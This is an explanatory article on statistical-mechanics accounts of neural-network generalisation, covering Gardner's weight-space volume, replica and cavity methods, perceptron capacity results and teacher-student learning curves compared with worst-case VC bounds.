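# Statistical-mechanics accounts of generalisation in neural networks: typical and atypical solutions in weight space

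## What it means to treat learning as a physical system

Statistical-mechanics accounts of generalisation use the physics of very large collections of particles to explain why a trained neural network gives correct answers on data outside its training set. Statistical mechanics dates from the second half of the nineteenth century, when James Clerk Maxwell, Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs derived the temperature and pressure of a gas from the average behaviour of its molecules, without following any single one. In the 1980s physicists began to apply the same mathematics to neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Physicists study what most points in this weight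 space are like, much as Boltzmann studied what most arrangements of molecules are like.

The success of networks with more weights than training examples needs explaining. Such a network usually has an enormous number of weight settings with zero training error, called interpolating solutions. These can differ widely in test error, the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source. It is easy to construct a bad one by training a network on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, plus 1,000 more with the labels swapped. If the network is large enough, it will fit all 2,000 labels (large image classifiers can fit even random labels), and so misclassify every photograph in the second thousand. As a solution for the first thousand alone, it has zero training error but is badly over-fitted. Ordinary training on the first thousand photographs nevertheless returns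 a good solution, although both solutions have the same training error.

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues pointed to early experiments with handwritten digits in which networks generalised well from fewer examples than they had weights. The standard worst-case guarantees of learning theory gave no information in that regime. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, still list this among the findings that need explaining. They note that simple gradient-descent methods reach solutions that generalise, although the networks have more free parameters than constraints.

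### Weights as particles, errors as energy

The simplest network to which the physics applies is the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In a binary perceptron each weight is either +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible settings. In a spherical perceptron the weights may take any values whose squares add up to N, so the settings form the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. For both kinds, the energy E(w) of a setting w is the number of training examples it gets wrong.

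The physicist Elizabeth Gardner brought this view to learning in the late 1980s, when she calculated the volume of weight space that fits the training data. Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) explain in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* that earlier models of neural networks had held the connections fixed and treated the activity of the neurons as the fluctuating particles. Gardner instead let the connections fluctuate and held the training examples fixed.

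| Physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| Microscopic state of the material | One setting of all N weights |
| Energy | Number of training errors, or a smoother training loss |
| Lowest-energy state | Setting with the fewest training errors; with none, an interpolating solution |
| Frozen disorder (irregularities fixed when the material formed) | The P training examples, drawn at random and then held fixed |
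| Temperature | Tolerance for training errors, or noise in the training |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the number, or volume, of settings that share a property |

A physical system in contact with a source of heat does not stay in its lowest-energy state. It moves among many states, and the Gibbs distribution gives the probability of each one:

P(w) = exp(−E(w)/T) / Z

Here T is the temperature. Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(w)/T) over all weight settings, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. One extra training error divides the probability of a setting by about 2.7 at T = 1 and by about 22,000 at T = 0.1. If any interpolating solutions exist, then as T falls towards zero the probability of settings with errors goes to zero and the distribution becomes uniform over the solutions. Z is then the number of solutions, or their volume if the weights vary continuously.

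Real training may not follow a Gibbs distribution. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assumed a noisy training process that leads to a Gibbs distribution with temperature T. The standard method today is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small batches of data, and the random choice of batches adds noise. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, match this noise to an "effective temperature". But they also warn that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights and the data, so SGD need not settle into a Gibbs distribution. It is safer to use the zero-temperature Gibbs distribution as a rule for counting solutions, and to treat its resemblance to training as a hypothesis.

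### Why counting decides what is typical

The number of possible arrangements of a system grows exponentially with its number of parts, so in a large system a small difference in the exponent makes a huge difference in the count. Suppose that a network with N weights has exp(0.30 N) interpolating solutions of kind A and exp(0.25 N) of kind B. At N = 100, A solutions outnumber B solutions by only about 150 to one. At N = 1,000, there are exp(300) of kind A and exp(250) of kind B, so the fraction of solutions that are B is about exp(−50), or two in 10^22. Someone drawing a billion solutions a second, uniformly at random, would wait on average more than 160,000 years for the first B. There are still many B solutions, since exp(250) is a number with 109 digits.

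Physicists therefore work with the exponents rather than the counts. The exponents 0.30 and 0.25 are entropies per weight. Solutions of kind A are typical, meaning they make up all but a vanishing fraction of the total as N grows, and solutions of kind B are atypical. When solutions run out in a binary network, their entropy reaches zero. With continuous weights, the volume of solutions shrinks to zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity.

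Temperature determines how the Gibbs distribution balances energy, here the number of training errors, against entropy, the logarithm of the number of weight settings with that energy. Suppose exp(300) weight settings make 100 training errors and exp(400) make 200. At T = 1 the two groups are equally probable, because their total Boltzmann weights are exp(300 − 100) and exp(400 − 200). At T = 2 the second group is more probable by a factor of exp(50) because it has more members, although each member is individually less probable. At T = 0.5 the first group is more probable by a factor of exp(100).

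Good and bad solutions compete in the same way as data accumulate. Physicists study this competition with the teacher-student model, which supplies data with a right answer. A network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels randomly drawn inputs, and a second network, the student, must recover the rule from these examples. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, compare the difference between this and random labelling to the difference between two systems of linear equations with more equations than unknowns. Such a system has no solution if the right-hand sides are arbitrary numbers, but it has at least one if they were computed from a particular answer. Likewise, a student with the same architecture as its teacher can always reach zero training error, however many examples it receives, whereas a network of a given size eventually cannot fit all the examples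 if their labels are random. Only the teacher-student model has a test error worth calculating, because random labels for new inputs cannot be predicted.

A student with a test error of ε gets each new random example right with probability 1 − ε, so it fits P independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^P. Haussler and colleagues built their theory on this fact by sorting all possible students into shells by test error, counting the students in each shell and multiplying by this probability. Suppose that N = 1,000 and, to use plausible invented numbers, that exp(690) weight settings have a test error of 0.5 and exp(400) have a test error of 0.2. About exp(343) of the settings with error 0.5 fit all of the first 500 examples, against exp(288) of those with error 0.2, so a typical interpolating solution is useless. After 800 examples the figures are exp(135) and exp(221), and a typical interpolating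 solution is one of the better ones, because the extra 300 examples removed useless settings faster than good ones. The argument assumes nothing about the training method.

The result in that example depended on the ratio of examples to weights, which physicists call the load and write as α = P/N. The load rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Calculations in this field let P and N grow without limit while α stays fixed, because the entropy of each shell and the logarithm of its survival probability then grow in proportion to N, and neither becomes negligible. Any claim that "most solutions generalise" therefore holds, if at all, at particular loads.

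The second recurring quantity is the overlap, which measures how similar two weight vectors are. For vectors w and w′ whose squared weights each sum to N, the overlap is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by N. Identical vectors have overlap 1, and unrelated ones have overlap close to 0. Two settings of 1,000 binary weights with overlap 0.9 differ in exactly 50 places. The overlap between a student and its teacher measures how much of the rule the student has recovered, and the overlap between two students that fit the same data measures how tightly the data confine the solutions.

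### Frozen disorder and spin glasses

Physicists already had tools for this kind of problem from studying spin glasses, an odd class of magnetic alloys. *They found hidden patterns in the climate and in other complex phenomena* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2021) describes a spin glass as a metal such as copper with a few iron atoms scattered through it at random. Each iron atom acts as a small magnet, or spin. In an ordinary magnet all the spins point the same way, but in a spin glass some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite directions, depending on where the atoms landed. Those positions stay fixed, so physicists call the disorder frozen, or quenched.

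Suppose that, of three spins, the first and second have lower energy when they agree, as do the second and third, but the first and third have lower energy when they disagree. No arrangement satisfies all three pairs, a situation physicists call frustration. Six of the eight possible arrangements violate one pair and the other two violate all three, so six different states share the lowest energy. With a great many spins and random interactions, frustration produces an energy landscape with many separate valleys, each a different compromise among the interactions. In the standard model of a spin glass, as Advani and colleagues describe it, the barriers between valleys grow without limit as the system gets larger, so a system that starts in one valley stays there.

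In learning, the training examples take the place of the random interactions. One example may push a weight up while another pushes it down, so the best setting is again a compromise. But frozen disorder does not always break the landscape into valleys. For the spherical perceptron with an energy that counts errors, each example rules out half of the sphere, and the weights that satisfy every example form a single connected region with no holes. With binary weights, this is no longer guaranteed, because the allowed settings are separate points.

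The overlap between two weight settings drawn independently from the Gibbs distribution for the same data shows which situation holds. If the data hardly constrain the weights, the overlap is close to 0. If there is one valley, it takes the same non-zero value for every pair. If there are several, it is higher when both settings fall in the same valley than when they fall in different ones. Giorgio Parisi found that the valleys of the standard spin-glass model form a hierarchy, with valleys inside valleys.

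### Averaging a volume and averaging its logarithm

The training examples are random, so the number of interpolating solutions varies between data sets. Theorists want the number for a typical data set, but averaging the number over data sets can greatly overestimate it. Suppose that, at N = 1,000, almost every data set has exp(200) solutions, while one in exp(100) is unusually easy and has exp(500). The rare data sets contribute exp(400) to the average and the typical ones only exp(200). The average is therefore about exp(400), far more than a typical data set has, because of data sets too rare to encounter in practice. Averaging the logarithm instead gives 200, with a negligible correction.

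Physicists call the logarithm of the average of Z the annealed result and the average of the logarithm of Z the quenched result. They usually want the quenched one. The logarithm of Z grows only in proportion to N and is normally self-averaging in large systems, meaning that nearly every data set gives nearly the same value per weight, whereas Z itself can vary between data sets by factors exponential in N. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* explains that an annealed average treats the disorder as fluctuating along with the particles. In a real spin glass the disorder stays fixed, as the training set does in learning. The annealed result is always at least as large as the quenched one, by Jensen's inequality.

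In a binary perceptron with N weights and random labels, each random example rules out any given weight setting with probability one half, so the average number of settings that survive P examples is exactly 2^(N−P). With 1,000 weights and 900 examples, that average is 2^100, or about 10^30 solutions. Yet Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural networks* that the quenched calculation, which describes typical data, puts the limit at a load of about 0.83 examples per weight. At the load of 0.9 in this example, nearly every large data set therefore has no solution, and the whole average comes from rare data sets with enormous numbers of solutions.

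Annealed calculations remain useful because they are much easier than quenched ones. The shell-counting argument above is annealed, since it multiplies each shell by an average survival rate. Haussler and colleagues turned it into a rigorous bound, using the fact that if the average number of surviving bad students is tiny, data sets that leave even one must be rare. Seung and colleagues compared the annealed approximation with the quenched theory for perceptrons and found it very good when the student could represent the teacher's rule exactly. When the student could not, the approximation in general gave the wrong shape for the curve of test error against number of examples.

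Physicists compute the quenched average with the replica method, which uses the fact that the logarithm of Z is the limit of (Z^n − 1)/n as n shrinks to zero. For Z = 10 and n = 0.001, the formula gives 2.305, against a true value of 2.303. The method helps because whole-number powers of Z are manageable. Z² counts pairs of solutions to the same data set and Z³ counts triples, so theorists average over the data for n copies of the network, called replicas, and then carry the resulting formula down to n = 0. After the averaging, the interaction between copies depends only on their overlaps. The simplest assumption, called replica symmetry, is that every pair of copies has the same overlap. This amounts to assuming a single valley, and the many-valley case is called replica symmetry breaking.

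The replica method's step from whole numbers of replicas to zero has no general proof, so Haussler and colleagues avoided the method. The method still has a good record. Mathematicians eventually proved Parisi's solution of the standard spin-glass model correct, and they confirmed the replica result for a student perceptron that learns using the distribution from which its teacher's weights were drawn.

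### Typical according to which measure

So far "most solutions" has meant most under a uniform count, which gives every interpolating solution the same weight. Other weightings are equally legitimate and can change which solutions are typical. The earlier example had exp(300) solutions of kind A and exp(250) of kind B. If a procedure is exp(60) times as likely to end at any particular B as at any particular A, the B solutions have total weight exp(310) against exp(300) for the A solutions. B is then typical for that procedure, though still rare under the uniform count.

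The most common alternative is a Bayesian weighting. It starts with a prior, which gives each weight setting a probability before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the setting would have produced the observed labels. Zdeborová and Krzakala show that the resulting posterior has exactly the form of a Gibbs distribution at T = 1, with an energy made up of one term from the data and one from the prior. If the student's prior matches the process that generated the teacher, and the student also knows how the labels arose, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a random draw from the posterior, so it is a typical solution. This generally fails when the prior is mismatched. For example, a teacher with weights of +1 and −1 is an ordinary candidate for a student that considers only such weights, but these binary settings have zero total volume on the sphere of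 all continuous weights.

The weighting of most practical interest is the one that training produces. Nobody can write it down in general, because it depends on the starting point, the loss and the noise of the algorithm, but there is good evidence that it can differ from the uniform count. Gabrié and colleagues observe that effective algorithms do not sample solutions uniformly and appear to favour those that generalise. In the binary perceptron, Zecchina and Perrupato describe typical solutions as isolated points far from one another, while successful algorithms find solutions in rare, dense clusters. That result concerns one small architecture with discrete weights and does not establish what happens in large networks with continuous weights.

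According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data, so training only has to reach a typical one. The rival view is that most settings that fit the data are isolated or mediocre, and that training works because it finds rare good ones.

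## 1988 to 1989: measuring the volume of weights that fit the data

Gardner took her question from the theory of associative memory. An associative memory is a network of N neurons, each active or silent, whose connections should make each of P stored activity patterns stable. In the mid-1980s physicists usually set the connections by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons when a pattern has them in the same state and weakens it otherwise. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky found that a memory built with this rule breaks down beyond about 0.14 patterns per neuron. In *The space of interactions in neural network models* (1988), Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible connections could store, whatever procedure found them, so her calculation lets the connections vary.

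A pattern is stable if the weighted input to each neuron from the others has the same sign as that neuron's state in the pattern. The problem therefore splits into a simpler one for each neuron, which is a perceptron that must classify P examples with about N weights, so the number of patterns per neuron is the same as the load α.

### The volume and the margin

Each example consists of an input vector x, made up of N independent standard normal numbers, and a label y of +1 or −1. The score of the example under weights w is

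Δ = y (w · x) / √N

and the perceptron classifies the example correctly when Δ is positive. Gardner demanded Δ ≥ κ for every example, where κ is the margin. If someone picks w without looking at the data, Δ is itself a standard normal number. A margin of 1 therefore asks every example to reach a score that a random weight vector reaches only 16% of the time. As Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, points out, the margin also determines how much noise an input can absorb before the perceptron's answer changes.

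The Gardner volume Z measures how much of weight space meets all P conditions. For the spherical perceptron it is a fraction of the sphere's surface, and for the binary perceptron it is a count out of the 2^N possible settings. Every setting counts equally, whether or not a training method would find it.

The labels in this calculation are random, a setting that physicists call the storage problem. There is no rule to learn, so every interpolating solution has a test error of exactly one half, whatever its margin and however typical it is. Gardner's volume therefore measures how much a network can memorise, not how well it generalises.

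### From many weights to one overlap

The quenched entropy is the average of ln Z over data sets, divided by N. The replica method calculates it from the average of Z^n. For weights on the sphere, Z^n is the probability that n weight vectors, picked independently and uniformly, all fit the same data.

Averaging over the data is easy if one holds the n vectors fixed and lets the examples vary. A random example gives n scores, one per vector. These are jointly normal with variance 1, and the correlation between any two is the overlap of their weight vectors. The chance that all n vectors fit the example thus depends only on their overlaps. For two vectors with overlap q, at margin 0, it is 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which is 1/4 for unrelated vectors, 1/3 at an overlap of 0.5 and 1/2 for identical vectors. The examples are independent, so the chance that all n vectors fit all P examples is the chance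 for one example raised to the power P.

The problem now involves only the overlaps. Vectors with high overlap are more likely to fit the data together, but they are also much rarer, since the density of pairs on the sphere with overlap q falls off roughly as (1 − q²)^(N/2). Both effects are exponential in N, so for large N one set of overlaps dominates the average. The saddle-point method identifies this set by finding the stationary point of an exponent.

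Gardner assumed replica symmetry, so that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q, and then took n to zero. The entropy per weight of the spherical perceptron becomes

s(q) = ½ ln(1 − q) + q / (2(1 − q)) + α ⟨ln H(u)⟩, with u = (κ − √q t) / √(1 − q)

Here H(u) is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds u, and the angle brackets denote an average over a standard normal number t. The first two terms come from the geometry of the sphere and the third from the data. The correct q minimises s(q) rather than maximising it, because the number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, is negative when n lies between 0 and 1.

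The third term has a direct meaning, which Mézard's *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989) showed by deriving Gardner's result without replicas. The cavity method adds one new example to a perceptron that already fits all the others. Across the existing solutions, the score of the new example is normally distributed with mean √q t and variance 1 − q, where t varies from one example to the next. H(u) is then the fraction of existing solutions that also fit the new example. In this picture, the single valley of replica symmetry is a cloud of solutions with one centre and one spread. Zecchina and Perrupato note that the cavity equations contain only physical quantities and that the method avoids the awkward limit n → 0.

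Setting the slope of s(q) to zero gives an equation for q:

q = α (1 − q) ⟨(g(u)/H(u))²⟩

where g is the standard normal density. It has no closed solution, but repeated substitution on a computer solves it quickly. At margin 0, q is about 0.31 at a load of 0.5, 0.59 at a load of 1 and 0.82 at a load of 1.5. The solutions thus close in on one another as examples accumulate.

At a load of 1 the entropy is about −0.86 per weight. Setting q = 0 gives the annealed result, −ln 2 or about −0.69, because each example halves the average volume. For 1,000 weights, the average volume is larger than the typical volume by a factor of about exp(163).

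### Capacity of the spherical perceptron

At margin 0, q approaches 1 as the load approaches 2. Two solutions drawn at random then point in almost the same direction. The region of solutions shrinks to a point, and the logarithm of its volume goes to minus infinity. The load at which this happens is the capacity α_c.

The formula for s(q) leads to α_c quickly. When q is close to 1, ln H(u) is close to zero for any example with t above κ, and close to −(κ − t)²/(2(1 − q)) for any example with t below it. The whole expression is then approximately

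(1 − αC) / (2(1 − q))

where C is the average squared shortfall, meaning the average of (κ − t)² with zero counted whenever t exceeds κ. If αC is less than 1, the expression rises to plus infinity as q approaches 1, so its minimum lies at some smaller q and the solutions occupy a positive volume. If αC is greater than 1, the expression falls to minus infinity and no volume remains. The capacity is therefore 1/C, which Gardner's formula expresses as an integral (after replacing t with −t):

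1/α_c = ∫ (t + κ)² exp(−t²/2) / √(2π) dt, from t = −κ to ∞

At margin 0 the integral is half the variance of a standard normal number, so 1/α_c = 1/2 and α_c = 2. For other margins, *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) gives the closed form (κ² + 1)Φ(κ) + κg(κ), where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below κ and g is the standard normal density. At margin 1 this is 2 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, so the capacity is about 0.52 examples per weight. At margin 2 the capacity is 0.20. The formula also gives the largest margin that any weights can achieve at a given load, which is about 0.47 at a load of 1.

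Thomas Cover had already found the value of 2 at margin 0 in 1965 by counting the regions into which hyperplanes divide a space (recounted in Gong and Li, 2026, *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*). His count implies that the chance of fitting P random labels with N weights equals the chance of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. For 1,000 weights, this is about 99% with 1,900 examples, exactly 50% with 2,000 and about 1.5% with 2,100. Gardner's calculation agrees with this exact result and extends it to other margins.

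The formula holds only for margins of zero or more. A negative margin tolerates small violations, so each example removes less than half of the sphere. Malatesta explains that the remaining region is no longer convex and can break into separate pieces before it disappears, so a single overlap q may not describe it.

### Capacity of the binary perceptron

When each of the N weights is +1 or −1, the average number of solutions for P examples at margin 0 is 2^(N−P). This sets an upper limit of one example per weight, beyond which nearly every data set has no solution.

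Switching to binary weights changes only one part of the replica calculation, the count of weight vectors with given overlaps. The part that comes from the data stays the same, because the chance that several vectors fit an example depends only on their overlaps. But the capacity criterion that worked on the sphere now fails. Nakajima shows that in the binary formula q reaches 1 at a load of 4/π, about 1.27, which is above the upper limit of 1 given by counting.

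The error is visible in the entropy, which for binary weights cannot be negative while any solution exists. The replica-symmetric entropy falls to zero at a load of about 0.833 and is negative beyond it. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) presents a solution with one step of replica symmetry breaking, the simplest version of the many-valley picture. This solution places the capacity at the load where the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero, which seemed to agree with the numerical results known at the time.

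At that load q is only about 0.56, so two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights just before the last solutions disappear. With spherical weights, by contrast, the solutions converge to a point as they run out. Krauth and Mézard's analysis also suggested that typical solutions have a frozen arrangement, and later work refined this into the prediction that they are isolated.

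The gap between 1 and 0.833 arises because a few data sets with enormous numbers of solutions dominate the annealed average. In these data sets, the inputs multiplied by their labels lean in a common direction. For typical data, the sum of these P vectors has a squared length close to PN. Averaging Z weights each data set by its number of solutions, and data sets chosen with that weighting have a squared length about 1 + 2α/π times as large. At a load of 0.833, that is an excess of 53%. For 1,000 weights, this excess is about twelve standard deviations, so such data never turn up in practice. Gong and Li use the same length to explain why arguments based on the average count fail for this model.

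A variant of the model, the symmetric binary perceptron, supports this explanation. Benjamin Aubin, Will Perkins and Lenka Zdeborová introduced it in 2019, and it requires every score to lie between −κ and κ. If w is a solution, then so is −w, so the solutions have no common direction for the data to lean towards. Gong and Li report that simple counting gives the exact capacity for this model.

### Which formulas are now theorems

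Mathematicians proved the spherical case first, using convexity. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, credit Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi with a 2003 proof of Gardner's volume formula for every margin of zero or more. For binary weights, Michel Talagrand proved the corresponding formula at small loads, and Erwin Bolthausen and colleagues later gave a different proof that covers a wider class of constraints.

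Formulas for all loads arrived only in 2026. Chen and Mourrat list two OpenAI preprints, dated 24 September, that establish the limiting log-volume of the binary and spherical perceptrons at every load and temperature. Other mathematicians proved related formulas in October. In their own paper, Chen and Mourrat look for a common structure behind such results. They track the entropy as the actual scores gradually replace independent noise, and show that the equation for this change has an explicit solution. Their complete proof covers a restricted class of binary models.

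The binary capacity took longer to establish than the spherical one because the solutions do not form a convex set. In the late 1990s Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Talagrand, proved only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (the mathematicians' name for the binary perceptron), proved that below 0.833 solutions exist with a probability that does not vanish as the network grows. They first ran approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that estimates where the solutions lie, and then counted only the solutions consistent with its output, because rare, leaning data sets would distort the average count of all solutions. Work by Changji Xu, and by Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun, showed that solutions disappear abruptly as the load increases, which raises the probability to nearly 1.

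In 2024, Dylan Altschuler and Konstantin Tikhomirov lowered the upper bound to 0.847, and Brice Huang's *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* lowered it to 0.833, matching Ding and Sun's lower bound. But both halves of the proof depended on unproved numerical conditions. Ding and Sun needed a certain function of one variable to be negative everywhere except at two points, and Huang needed a function of two variables never to be positive anywhere on the plane. Ordinary numerical calculation supported both conditions but could not prove them because of rounding errors.

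Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both conditions and so completed the proof. The verification uses interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks the largest possible rounding error and so proves each inequality it checks. Huang's condition was harder to verify because the function equals zero at one point and approaches zero again far out on the plane, where checking finitely many cells is not enough. Shmalo changed coordinates so that the whole plane fits inside a bounded region. Near the point where the function is zero, the proof bounds it from above by curves that bend downwards along every ray. Several constants in a preprint version of Ding and Sun's argument failed the stricter check, and Shmalo replaced them. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work under Shmalo's supervision. The capacity at margin 0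 lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

Nakajima had earlier proved, without a computer, that the binary equations for q have exactly one solution at every load below the point where q reaches 1. Ding and Sun had relied on a numerical check for one step of that argument at margin 0.

Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, treat the binary capacity at margin 0 as settled. At other margins, Huang's upper bound still depends on numerical conditions that change with the margin. The theorem at margin 0 also holds when the inputs are +1 or −1 instead of normally distributed, and for many other distributions, provided the entries of each input are independent. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so the capacity of 0.833 does not directly apply to real images.

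## 1989 to 1996: predicting the test error of a typical solution

Gardner's volume calculation becomes a theory of generalisation when the labels follow a rule. Gardner and Bernard Derrida were among the first to use such a rule, in work that appeared in 1989, a year after Gardner's death. They labelled the examples with a teacher perceptron and considered the students that agree with it on all of them. The weight space and the uniform measure over it are the same as before, but each of these students now has a test error, and the calculation predicts the error that nearly all of them share.

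### Sorting students by test error

Suppose that the inputs are standard normal, so that they have no preferred direction. Teacher and student each divide the input space with a flat boundary through the origin, and they disagree about an input exactly when it falls between the two boundaries. If the student's overlap with the teacher is R, the angle between the boundaries is arccos(R) and the test error is

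ε = arccos(R) / π

A student unrelated to the teacher has an overlap of R = 0 and gets 50% of new inputs wrong. A student with R = 0.9 still gets 14% wrong.

On the sphere, bad students vastly outnumber good ones. *Retarded Learning* (Herschkowitz and Opper) gives the density of students with overlap R as proportional to (1 − R²)^((N−3)/2). In terms of the error ε, the entropy per weight is ln sin(πε), relative to its maximum at ε = 0.5. With 1,000 weights, students with error near 0.25 are rarer than those with error near 0.5 by a factor of about exp(347).

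The training examples work in the opposite direction. A student with error ε fits all P of them with probability (1 − ε)^P, so the average volume of interpolating students with error ε is exponential in N times

ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε)

The typical error is the one that maximises this sum. Setting the slope to zero gives

π cot(πε) = α / (1 − ε)

At a load of α = 5, the solution is ε ≈ 0.155. When ε is small, the left side is close to 1/ε, so at high loads the error falls as 1/α.

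At a load of 5 with 1,000 weights, the volume of interpolating students peaks sharply at an error near 0.155. The volume near 0.25 is about exp(183) times smaller than at the peak, because students with a higher error are less likely to fit every example. The volume near 0.05 is about exp(510) times smaller than at the peak. Students with that error are more likely to fit every example, but they occupy very little of the sphere.

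### From the average data set to a typical one

This calculation is annealed, and the replica method gives the curve for typical data. The teacher fits the examples and comes from the same uniform distribution as the students, so it enters the calculation as one more replica. The overlap between a typical student and the teacher therefore equals the overlap q between two typical students, and Gardner's equation for q changes to

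q = 2α ⟨g(u)² / H(u)⟩, with u = t √(q / (1 − q))

In the cavity picture, H(u) is the fraction of existing solutions that give a new example a particular label. The teacher is a typical solution, so it gives the example that label with probability H(u). Labels that more solutions agree on are therefore more likely, whereas Gardner's random labels were independent of the solutions' predictions.

Solving the equation numerically gives the following test errors for the spherical student.

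| Load α | Annealed | Typical solution (replica) | Centre of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.240 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.044 |

At high loads, the replica theory predicts an error of about 0.625/α, while the annealed theory predicts 1/α. At least for this student at zero temperature, the annealed theory therefore approximates the shape of the curve better than its height, which qualifies Seung and colleagues' judgement that it is a very good approximation for learnable rules.

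The last column of the table describes the central solution, which is the average of all the others. Each training example imposes a condition that is linear in the weights, so this average also has zero training error. Its overlap with the teacher is √q, which is higher than the typical value q. It gives the same answers as a majority vote among all the solutions, and for a student that knows how the teacher was generated, no other prediction has a lower expected error. Even in the simplest learnable problem, some atypical solutions generalise much better than the typical one, and an algorithm that aims for the centre will do better than the uniform count predicts.

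The exact prediction assumes standard normal inputs, a teacher drawn uniformly from the sphere, and N growing without limit at a fixed load. Under these assumptions, interpolating students whose test error differs from the replica value by more than any fixed amount occupy a fraction of the solution volume that shrinks exponentially with N. Large-deviation theorems from 2024 to 2026 are statements of the same kind. These rare students include some that generalise better than the typical student and some that generalise worse. The typical error can also be high. At a load of 0.5, with two weights per example, it is about 0.41, hardly better than guessing. In this model, most solutions generalise well only when examples clearly outnumber weights.

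### The jump to perfect generalisation

With binary weights the errors form discrete steps. A student that differs from the teacher in j of its N weights has an overlap of 1 − 2j/N, and the number of such students is the number of ways to choose j weights out of N. The entropy per weight becomes

s(ε) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with p = sin²(πε/2)

where p is the fraction of weights that differ. The annealed calculation again maximises s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε), but the teacher now has to be counted separately. It is a single point, always fits the data and contributes an entropy of exactly zero.

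With 1,000 weights and a load of 1, an average of about exp(157) wrong students fit the data, along with the one right student, which is identical to the teacher. Most of the wrong students have an error near one third. At a load of 1.4 their average number is down to about exp(14), and most have an error near 0.26. At a load of 1.5 it is about exp(−15), so almost certainly no wrong student remains. The average falls to one at a load of about 1.448, where the remaining wrong students still have an error of about 0.25. Beyond that load, the only solution that fits the data is the teacher, which has an error of zero.

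The error cannot fall gradually because the students closest to the teacher are eliminated early. Changing one weight out of 1,000 already produces an error of about 2%. At a load of 1, each such student classifies every example correctly with a probability of about exp(−20), and there are only 1,000 of them. Haussler and colleagues describe the surviving wrong students as lying in a ring around the teacher, whose inner and outer edges are the errors at which s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε) passes through zero. At a load of 1 the ring runs from an error of about 0.085 to 0.5. At 1.4 it runs from about 0.19 to 0.32, and at 1.448 it closes at about 0.25 without having reached the teacher. On the sphere, by contrast, there are students arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the whole set of surviving students contracts towards it.

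Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. The system switches from one competing state to another while the two are still quite different. In a continuous transition, by contrast, the two states merge at the changeover.

The replica calculation moves the jump to a load of about 1.245, again from an error of roughly a quarter. Between 1.245 and 1.448, the average number of wrong solutions is still exponentially large, but only because of rare data sets, and a typical data set has none. The gap between 1 and 0.833 for random labels has the same cause. Haussler and colleagues report that enumerating every student, for networks of up to 32 weights, gives results that agree with the replica picture.

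Mathematicians could prove the jump without replicas, because an upper bound on the average number of wrong solutions is enough. Baum and Lyuu showed in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) that at a load of 2.0821 the probability that any student other than the teacher fits the data is of order 2^(−√N). Their inputs had entries of +1 and −1, so the result does not depend on normally distributed data. Lyuu and Rivin found the exact threshold for the average in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. The expected number of wrong solutions grows exponentially with N at loads up to 1.44797 and shrinks as 2^(−c√N), where c is a positive constant, at higher loads. They also computed the expected number directly for networks of up to 1,000,002 weights. The √N comes from the teacher's nearest neighbours, which have errors of order 1/√N and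 are the last wrong solutions to be eliminated.

These theorems cover every interpolating solution. Past a load of 1.448, only one solution is left, so it no longer matters whether a training method favours typical or unusual ones.

### Comparison with worst-case bounds

In the same years computer scientists used a different theory of generalisation, developed by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It measures a class of networks by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with N continuous weights, d is N. If some network in the class represents the rule, every network that fits P examples has a test error of at most order d/P, up to logarithmic factors. If none does, the bound on the excess test error over the best network in the class is of order √(d/P).

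These bounds hold for every input distribution and every rule in the class. They are close to the best possible of their kind, since for any class some input distribution produces errors nearly as large. However, they describe the worst input distribution and the worst interpolating solution together. They are uninformative when P is smaller than d, and they make every learning curve look like one of two smooth power laws.

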